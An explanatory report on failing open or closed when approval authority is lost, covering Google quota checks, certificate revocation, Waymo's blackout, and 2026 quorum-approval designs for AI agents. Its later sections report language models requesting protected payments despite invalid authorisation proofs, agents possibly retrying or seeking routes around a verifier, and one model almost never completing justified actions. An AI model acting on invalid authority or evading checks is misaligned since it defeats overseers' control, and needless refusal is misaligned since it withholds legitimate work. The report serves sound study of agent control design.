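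Failing open makes sense for quota checks, since the worst result is usually a few callers exceeding their share for an hour or two. An access check that failed open could let a stranger read or delete another customer's data. The billing check is more like the quota check because Google can collect the money later. Failing open on the abuse check would readmit callers that Google had blocked, so it is closer to the access check.

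On 12 June, the quota code apparently crashed a program that other checks also needed, so telling services to ignore quota errors wouldn't have been enough. Running the quota check separately would have helped more, because the access check could have kept working and rejecting unauthorised requests.

The invoice agent's spending limit resembles a quota but protects security, so it should fail closed. The agent's per-minute request limit can fail open because it only keeps the signers from being overloaded.

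Google's staged installation didn't help because the policy data that triggered the fault arrived everywhere at once. To avoid this, the company should also install each new policy on two of the five signers first and test it there with realistic requests. If the policy crashes both, the other three can still form a quorum.

### Browsers that accepted certificates they couldn't check

A web certificate is a signed statement that links a site's name to its public key. Certificate authorities, such as Let's Encrypt, issue these certificates. If someone steals a site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate, or cancel it before it expires. For many years, browsers could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority whether a certificate was still valid.

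Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the problem with revocation checks in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). A browser that asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer can refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). Browsers generally chose soft-fail because checks often fail for harmless reasons. A hotel's wireless network, for example, may block the check on the certificate for its own login page. With hard-fail, an attacker could also make many websites unreachable by flooding one certificate authority's servers.

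Let's Encrypt's OCSP service received about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, or more than 140,000 a second (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). If all the software sending them had used hard-fail, a one-minute outage could have blocked about 8 million connections.

Soft-fail checks give almost no protection against the attacker they are meant to stop. An attacker with a stolen site key must intercept the victim's connection to use it, perhaps by running a fake wireless network. The attacker can then also block the OCSP query, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate. Langley concluded that the checks were useless for browsers.

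He made an exception for signed programs because an attacker who emails one may not control the victim's network, in which case blocking the query would take a second attack. The invoice company could face either situation. A fraudster who emails a false invoice normally can't stop the verifier from learning that the company has cancelled a permission, but an intruder on the company's network might be able to, as might an agent that can change the verifier's network settings.

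The harm from soft-fail is much harder to measure than the harm from Google's refusals. Ventrata could see at once that its checkout was failing, but a user deceived by a revoked certificate sees an ordinary page and has nothing to report.

### Stapling, short lifetimes and local lists

In stapling, the website fetches a signed OCSP statement in advance and sends it with its certificate, so the browser doesn't have to ask the authority. Stapling alone doesn't stop a thief, who can leave the statement out. A certificate extension called Must-Staple therefore required browsers to refuse any connection without a statement. Because a statement is valid for several days, a website could get a new one well before the old one expired and keep working through a short outage at the authority. A thief could still reuse a statement from before the revocation, but only until it expired.

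Must-Staple failed in practice. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, explains that few browsers supported it and that popular web servers handled stapling in ways that could take sites offline. Certificate authorities and browser makers had already voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt began rejecting all new Must-Staple requests in May 2025 and turned off OCSP that August.

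A shorter lifetime makes revocation less important. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that any site could get a Let's Encrypt certificate that lasts 160 hours. A stolen key is then useful for less than a week, even if no browser receives notice of the theft. These certificates remain optional, and Let's Encrypt plans to cut its default lifetime only from 90 days to 45 over the next few years, because many sites haven't fully automated their renewals. The same reasoning applies to an agent's expiring permission, which lasts minutes instead of days.

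Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates in May 2026, which did little harm because certificates already in use remained valid. According to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the authority stopped after finding that some of its own certificates lacked a required field. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026) puts the stoppage at just under two and a half hours. A site that renews its 160-hour certificate two days before expiry could have withstood a stoppage almost 20 times as long.

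Firefox instead keeps a list of revoked certificates on the user's device. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), the browser updates this list every 12 hours, using about 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's equivalent list contained only about 1% of all revocations. Firefox planned to stop using OCSP for the most common type of certificate from version 142, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that the list also came to Android phones in version 145. An attacker now gains nothing by blocking a single query and would have to block the updates for much longer.

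A local revocation list still fails open when an entry is missing. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that a database fault temporarily left recent revocations out of its published lists. Software that relied on those lists alone would have accepted the revoked certificates. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of error in mind when they preferred mechanisms that list what is permitted over those that list what is excluded. The company's verifier could keep a local list of cancelled permissions, but it should also enforce expiry times in case the list is incomplete.

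### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still request remote confirmation before it goes. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the slow answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

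Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a confirmation service can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A service with four times the capacity it normally needs can still fail if one event triggers requests from many cars at the same time.

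A car stopped at a junction, unlike an unpaid invoice, takes up space that other vehicles need, including ambulances. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street might require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a remote service that treats each car separately. Agents could get stuck in a similar way if one locks an account that others need while it waits for the signers. If the signers then answered requests in order of arrival, they might reach the most important one last.

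Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Parking was the safe state, but a stopped car had to move before it could park. An agent should therefore ask for permission while it can still wait safely, or have a pre-authorised way to reach a safe state. If the invoice agent has to make two linked payments, it should get both permissions before it sends the first.

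Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It is giving cars more information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

The change to the cars seems sensible, since a car with information about a power cut has less need to request confirmation at a dark light. But it also lets the car do more without a check. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation, or how often a remote check prevented a mistake, so the figure can't establish that fewer checks would be safe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes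 Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That would be a harder test, because the mobile network might fail along with the traffic lights.

### Comparing the costs of refusing and allowing

| System | Who could exploit an outage | Whether a wrong approval can be undone | Requests at one time | Harm from refusing | Harm from allowing |
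|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quota check | Callers who want more than their share | Mostly, by restoring the limits | Requests from customers worldwide | About 3 hours of failures across many services | Possible overload |
| Certificate revocation | A thief with a site's key who can intercept traffic | Often not, if the thief obtains passwords | Over 140,000 a second at one authority | Websites become unreachable | Users trust an impostor |
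| Waymo's confirmations | Nobody did in December 2025 | Not if the car hits someone | A sudden rise across one city | Blocked streets | A possible collision |
| The invoice agent's cluster | A thief with a cancelled permission or a false invoice | Sometimes, if the bank can recall the money | Usually few, but many after a shared fault | Late payments | Stolen money |

The invoice cluster is most like certificate revocation because an attacker may cause an outage to avoid the check. But it operates at a smaller scale, so a company with a few hundred invoices a day can refuse them all for an hour without the disruption that hard-fail would have caused on the web. As with Google's system, one bad policy can disable every signer, and many agents may retry together when the signers return. Google recommends waiting for a random, increasing time between attempts to spread out the retries. The cluster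 resembles Waymo's service if people approve the requests, or if agents control equipment that can't safely be left waiting.

A simple calculation can help the company choose a default for each kind of action. Let r be the share of requests during an outage that a working check would have refused. Allowing one of these costs L on average, and delaying a legitimate request costs D. Letting everything through then costs r·L per request, while refusing everything costs (1 − r)·D. Allowing is cheaper only if

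r·L < (1 − r)·D.

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is false and each is for 40,000 euros. Approving them all during an outage costs the company an average of 40 euros per invoice, so it should refuse them unless delaying a genuine invoice costs more than about 40 euros. If an attacker causes the outage and half of the waiting invoices are false, the company should refuse them unless delaying a genuine one costs more than 40,000 euros.

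Google's quota check has a low r and a low L, so failing open is clearly right. With certificates, r is tiny for most users but close to 1 for someone whose connection a thief has intercepted, and a browser can't distinguish between the two cases. For Waymo, D varies because each stopped car can delay many others, and the harm grows as more cars wait. A company whose agents share accounts or equipment should expect the same effect and measure the delay for the whole group.

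The company can estimate r for ordinary faults by counting how often its signers refuse requests when all five are working. That record is a poor guide to outages caused by an attacker, so the company should set r much higher for any action that could benefit a thief.

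## What proposals and tests for AI agents say about lost authority

Several designs published in 2026 require signed approval before an AI agent acts, and most block the action if they can't get that approval. Their tests mainly confirm that the software rejects bad or missing signatures. There is much less evidence about what happens to an agent's work when the signers become unavailable.

### Fifteen minutes to collect the approvals

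EP-QUORUM, a set of rules for joint human approval, closely resembles the invoice company's permissions. Schrock (2026) describes it in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, an internet-draft, which is a working document that individuals can submit to the IETF. Version 04 appeared in September 2026, has no standards status and expires in March 2027.

EP-QUORUM is a multi-signature scheme, in which each approver signs the exact action with a key on their own device. The verifier then applies a predicate, a test whose only results are "satisfied" and "not satisfied". For a 3-of-5 rule on the 40,000-euro invoice, the predicate requires that:

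- the policy is well formed and names the eligible approvers and their roles;
- every signature is valid, covers this exact payment and comes from someone on the list;
- the approvers are different people with different keys, and none of them requested the payment;
- at least three of them have signed;
- the approvals carry times no more than 15 minutes after the first one, unless the policy sets another limit;
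- the approvals follow a fixed order, if the policy demands one.

The verifier refuses if any check fails or gives an unclear result. It must also get the policy and the list of approvers from a source it already trusts, because an attacker could otherwise supply a weaker policy along with the approvals.

Two approvals authorise nothing under this rule, not even a smaller payment. One invalid signature also makes the whole set invalid, even if three others are valid, so the program that collects approvals has to reject an invalid signature when it arrives.

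The 15-minute window limits how long an attacker who already has two approvals can spend trying to get a third. It also requires the approvers to be available at about the same time. Suppose one person has signed and each of the other four has a 70% chance of answering within 15 minutes. The chance that at least two of them answer in time is 92%. If two of the four are on leave, the remaining two must both answer, and the chance falls to 49%, so about half of the company's attempts fail even though three approvers are at work. A one-hour window would raise the chance to 90% if each person answers within the hour 95% of the time.

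The verifier applies the window by comparing the times stated in the approvals, and Schrock warns that this doesn't prevent backdating. The verifier therefore also needs its own clock and expiry rule.

Requiring a fixed order reduces availability more. In an ordered 3-of-5 policy, the first three people on the list must sign, and the fourth and fifth can't replace them. If each approver is unavailable 1% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, the company can't approve payments for about 11 days a year, compared with 5 minutes when any three can sign. Ordering is worth the extra downtime only if a later approver needs to see an earlier one's decision.

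An approver can also sign a refusal, which is final for that approval request. The draft does not specify how much one refusal should count if three other people approve.

Schrock also warns that reassembling a secret from its shares doesn't prove that people reviewed the action. One person might hold three of the shares, or three programs might have released theirs automatically. A company that wants human review therefore needs each person's signed approval as well as the cluster's signature. Either can become unavailable on its own, and starting spare machines would restore the signing quorum but not replace missing reviewers.

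The main test suite contains 11 cases. The verifier should accept two and reject nine, including one with too few approvals. Versions of the verifier in JavaScript, Python and Go must agree on every case, but one team maintains all three in the same repository. Schrock acknowledges that their agreement shows consistency and doesn't replace independent testing.

The draft warrants caution because versions up to 03 wrongly claimed to prove the order in which people had approved an action. Someone could prepare all the approvals beforehand, have people sign them in reverse and present them in the expected order. Version 04 fixes this by having each person sign a hash of the previous person's completed approval, but nobody has yet published a formal proof of the new method.

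### A halt that only people can lift

Once an agent has stopped, someone has to decide whether it may start again. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a signed record, called an Accountability Proof Block, for this decision. The surrounding system estimates how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the estimate stays above a limit for a set time, the halt counts as persistent, and the system may not on its own lift the halt or change the baseline.

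The system first fills in an evidence block with the drift estimate, the time, the cause, a unique event number, and hashes of the baseline and of the agent's activity log. A person then adds a decision (to resume, to refuse or to change the baseline), a reason and a scope. The person's signature covers both parts, so changing either the evidence or the decision invalidates the signature. In the version for several signers, at least t different people sign the same evidence and decision.

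Fernandez proves that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed block, but for persistent halts the proof assumes that someone with a valid key signs. The stated scope excludes an unreachable signing device, which is the main problem in quorum loss. Fernandez leaves such failures to a discussion of possible extensions, including threshold signing, role-based limits and links to policy software. None of these extensions covers quorum loss, which would leave the agent halted with neither ending available.

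The first experiment supports the proof only for cases where a signer is available. It produced 3,812 halts, of which 2,012 ended in automatic recovery and 1,800 in a signed block. A programmed policy, not a person, made the decisions, using one registered key. Under the default settings, it resumed the agent all 1,800 times. This signer could not be asleep, offline or unsure, so no halt could remain unresolved for those reasons.

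Another experiment tested the rule for several signers on 7,000 events:

| Signatures supplied | Signatures required | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, two or three valid ones | The same number | 3,000 | All accepted |
| One fewer than required | Two or three | 2,000 | All refused as too few |
| One valid and one forged | Two | 1,000 | All refused as invalid |
| One person's signature counted twice | Two | 1,000 | All refused as duplicates |

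The last two rows represent an attacker with one stolen key, who failed in all 2,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the software counts signers correctly, though the number of attempts adds little to it because each thousand repeats the same deterministic check with new data. The separate error messages let operators retry when there are too few signatures and investigate when one is invalid.

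The 2,000 events with too few signatures come closest to quorum loss, but each ended when the verifier refused, so they don't show how long an agent would wait, what it would do meanwhile or whether anyone would receive an alert. Further tests covered clock errors, a wrong public key, simultaneous writes, altered logs and repeated submissions, but none removed a signer.

The clock test reveals a practical problem for human signers. The verifier accepted evidence 299 seconds old and rejected it at 301 seconds, so it would refuse a decision signed by someone who spent six minutes studying the evidence. The system would then have to collect new evidence and ask again. The definition of the multi-signer version omits this age check, which helps slow signers but could allow an old decision to restart an agent after its circumstances have changed. The company would do better to keep an age limit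 and base it on how quickly its staff respond.

### When the authority can't be reached

Most other proposals from 2026 rely on a central service to authorise agents. They all stop unauthorised actions when that service is unavailable, but they differ in how they handle unfinished work.

#### Denying, deferring or pausing

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that denies or defers an action if it can't complete the authorisation check. In tests on a single computer, it denied or deferred all 200 actions when the check timed out or someone used the kill switch. The paper reports denials and deferrals as one figure, although they affect an agent differently. An agent that is denied a payment to a supplier may look for another way to make it, while a deferred request stays pending until someone decides.

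A deferred request can become outdated while it waits. Faramesh ties each approval to a version of the policy and a record of the system's state, and the software that carries out the action rejects the approval if either has changed. None of 50,000 attempts to act under an old policy succeeded. In another test, 500 threads waited for one human decision, and half of them received it within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival. This test measured how quickly a decision reaches the waiting threads, so it doesn't cover what happens if no decision arrives.

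Refusal also works only if agents can't avoid the check. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. But Fatmi separately reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, defined as the share of attempts that didn't run without a valid approval. Taken literally, that means seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. A company would still need to know whether any of those attempts took effect.

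*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a design that lets agents keep working on proposals during an outage but pauses anything that would affect the outside world. When the connection returns, the central service compares the facts, policies and software versions behind each proposal with the current ones. Proposals unaffected by the changes go on to the normal checks, and the agent must redo the rest. If a reply was lost, the agent resends the request with the same identifier and receives the original decision, so it doesn't trigger a second payment.

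This approach is more selective than letting every old invoice request expire. An invoice prepared before the outage could go ahead if the order, the supplier's account and the company's rules were all unchanged. But the service can compare only the information each proposal lists, so a change to the supplier's account might go unnoticed if the agent did not list that account.

#### Stopping every agent after a time limit

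*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) limits how long an agent in a regulated field such as healthcare can act without contact with an attestation authority, a service that confirms its control software is running the approved code and policy. The software contacts the authority regularly. In the healthcare example, it blocks all of the agent's actions if it can't reach the authority for more than 60 seconds.

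The limit works much like an expiring permission. Sharma assumes that 5,000 agents together make 500,000 recommendations an hour, so they could make about 8,000 in the last minute before they stop. In Sharma's example, a regulator has just halved the maximum dose of a cancer drug for children. An agent with an outdated policy might recommend twice the new maximum, which is a strong argument for a short limit. The argument is weaker for an agent that monitors patients, because stopping it may not lead to a safe state.

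Sharma admits that an attacker who keeps the network cut can halt every agent in the affected area. Sharma recommends several routes to the authority, which make the attack harder but still possible. The rule also makes no exception for an agent's own call for help, whereas AuthGuard-R allows a small set of emergency actions. Sharma does list alerting an operator as a response to a long outage.

The evidence for EHV comes from model checking, in which a program explores every state of a simplified design. The model had one agent and three possible actions. The check covered 324 distinct states, including network failures, and found none that permitted a forbidden action. Sharma leaves testing under a real network failure to future work, so nobody has measured how quickly the agents would stop or recover.

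EHV also has a much weaker mode for computers without the secure hardware it needs, in which it audits actions after they happen. A company that adopted this mode would be choosing to fail open.

#### One outage for every agent

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, accept that when a fail-closed governance service goes down, every agent it governs stops. The service must therefore be as reliable as the most critical agent requires. If an invoice agent and an agent that controls a cooling plant share one cluster, the cluster must be reliable enough for the cooling plant, even though invoices can wait. Giving the cooling agent a separate cluster or some pre-approved actions would probably cost less than making every approval equally reliable.

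Oswal and Cadeddu also draw two practical lessons from their private pilot projects, which they present as design experience without measured results. Agents often retry after a refusal, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep one record for each type of unrecognised action instead of one for each attempt. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop could fill the database. One of their checking programs also did no checking for 50 days while reporting that it was ready, because its status depended on the absence of errors. A program that does nothing produces no errors, so the invoice company should have its monitor count completed checks.

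#### A control service that lost its majority

Salas also reports the test closest to a real loss of quorum. It examined a fallback design for companies that can't route every action through one central service. Three local gateways could authorise actions, relying on a three-member cluster of etcd, a database that needs a majority of its members to agree on each change. When the cluster lost its majority, the gateways allowed no improper action. Recovery took 545 milliseconds, longer than the 500-millisecond limit Salas had set before the test.

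The majority rule resembles a 2-of-3 threshold, but the database members agree on stored data rather than sign permissions. They also ran locally, without agents in the middle of real tasks. The result shows that control software can lose a majority without letting improper actions through, but the half-second figure doesn't indicate how long the company would wait for signers in other cities or for a person on leave.

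| Work | Response to unreachable authority | Evidence about missing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Schrock | Refuse, even with some approvals | Verifier test with too few approvals |
| Fernandez | Keep the agent halted until people sign | 2,000 events with too few signatures |
| Fatmi | Deny or defer | 200 time-outs or kill-switch orders |
| Salas | Pause and check the work again later | A database cluster that lost its majority |
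| Sharma | Block all actions after a time limit | Model checking, no measurements |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | Refuse, which stops every governed agent | Design experience, no measurements |

### How language models respond to invalid approvals

An agent's behaviour affects the consequences of an outage. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four language models invalid proofs of authorisation in 48 simulated tasks and recorded how often each model still requested a protected action, such as a payment. Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2% and GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool checked the proofs itself and blocked every request.

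After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the models an up-to-date record of the true situation. The models then chose a safe way to continue every time, such as asking for confirmation. This is encouraging, but an agent may not receive such a record during an outage. It may also face hours of refusals, whereas the models had to respond to each refusal only once.

A separate test reused old proofs with visibly outdated details. Requests for the protected action fell by 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude, 33 for Nemotron and only 3 for Llama. Some agents might therefore stop requesting an action when their permission has visibly expired. The verifier still has to enforce the expiry time, because a model like Llama would keep making nearly as many requests.

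### A two-of-three rule that Claude rarely used

A system that refuses everything never makes a false payment, so tests also need to measure how much legitimate work gets done. Zhu and colleagues created two versions of each task. Both showed the model the same claim, for example that someone had approved a 100-dollar reimbursement, but the claim was true in only one version and the model couldn't tell which. "True-state utilisation" is the share of true versions in which the protected action goes ahead. The researchers can count either the model's requests or the actions the tool completes.

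Under a 2-of-3 signing rule, only 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's justified actions went ahead, a measure called true-state utilisation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rule may make the agent less useful. If utilisation were generally this low, it would be a serious objection to threshold approval, since the agent would do almost nothing even when the cluster was healthy.

The result doesn't establish this, because the experiment varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers but didn't take any signers offline. The need for two signatures can't fully explain Claude's inaction either. Under a different rule that required two particular signers, Claude chose the protected action in 33.3% of false cases (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 50%) when both signers were compromised and could supply a valid proof. Something else about the 2-of-3 tasks must have mattered, perhaps how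 they described the rule or the proof.

Claude's general caution may also have contributed. In a separate study of 60 tasks, Claude never chose the protected action when a false claim was unsigned, while Llama chose it 98.3% of the time. A model that needs a lot of evidence before acting could score poorly under any signing rule.

In a later check of 80 tasks, Llama completed every justified action, whether the rule required a single signer, two particular signers or any two of three signers. But Llama was the only model to pass an earlier screening based partly on behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge could exclude a model for being cautious. The result shows that a model can work with a 2-of-3 rule, but a more cautious model might behave differently.

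Claude's result is also uncertain because of the sample. The study used 120 synthetic tasks across several conditions, and Zhu and colleagues warn readers not to treat 120 as the sample size for any one condition. To test whether the threshold reduces usefulness, researchers could give one model the same true claims with valid proofs under a single-signer rule and a 2-of-3 rule. If the model rarely acted under either rule, the threshold wouldn't be the cause.

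The invoice company should make a similar comparison before it tests an outage. Suppose its agent submits only 80 of every 100 genuine invoices when all five signers are available. If 75 of 100 go through on a day with an outage, the outage accounts for at most five of the missing payments. Without knowing the usual figure of 80, the company might blame the outage for all 25.

### Removing signers during live tasks

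None of these results comes from a production system that lost its quorum while governing agents, or from a test that removed threshold signers while an agent was working. The invoice company could run such a test on a copy of its system, with the same agent and 3-of-5 cluster but a simulated bank.

The testers would first record a day without faults. They would then remove one, two or three signers at different moments, such as before a request, during signing, or between two linked payments. Removing one or two signers shows whether the spares take over, and removing three shows what happens when the quorum is lost. The causes should also vary. A signer might crash, lose its connection, answer late or refuse the invoice. At least one fault should also disable the staff chat, to check that alerts arrive another way.

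The settings from the earlier examples give results to compare against:

| Measure | What to record | Target for the invoice cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Payments without a valid permission, and genuine requests blocked while three signers remain | None of either |
| Remaining authority | Time and money spent after the third signer disappears | At most 10 minutes and 2,000 euros |
| Unfinished work | Tasks stopped halfway, and duplicate payments after the restart | Staff can find every stopped task, with no duplicates |
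| Alerts | Time until a person responds, and whether they identify the cause | A warning when the second signer disappears |
| Recovery | Time from the third signer's return to the first new permission and to the end of the backlog | No old request goes ahead without a new check |

The testers should include some false invoices that only they know about, to see whether signers check less carefully when they face a backlog. They should also record how often the agent retries and whether it looks for a way around the verifier. Both behaviours could make an outage worse, and a test that ends at the first refusal would not show them.

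To compare policies, the company would repeat the same faults under each one. In one set of runs, the system would refuse all payments; in another, it would allow only pre-approved actions; and in a third, it would accept two signers for small amounts. Some runs should include an attacker who holds stolen keys and can cut the signers' connections, because the fallback's main danger arises only with such an attacker.

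If 299 varied runs produced no wrongful payment, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate for such faults was below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take 2,995 such runs. Each run needs a different combination of task, fault and timing, because repeating one check adds little evidence. With 20 copies of the system, 299 one-hour runs would take about 15 hours.

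Human signers can't repeat the exercise that often. If staff handled all 12 monthly drills in a year correctly, their true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the same level of confidence. The company could learn fairly quickly whether its software refuses, stops and restarts correctly, but it would need years of drills to be equally sure of its staff.
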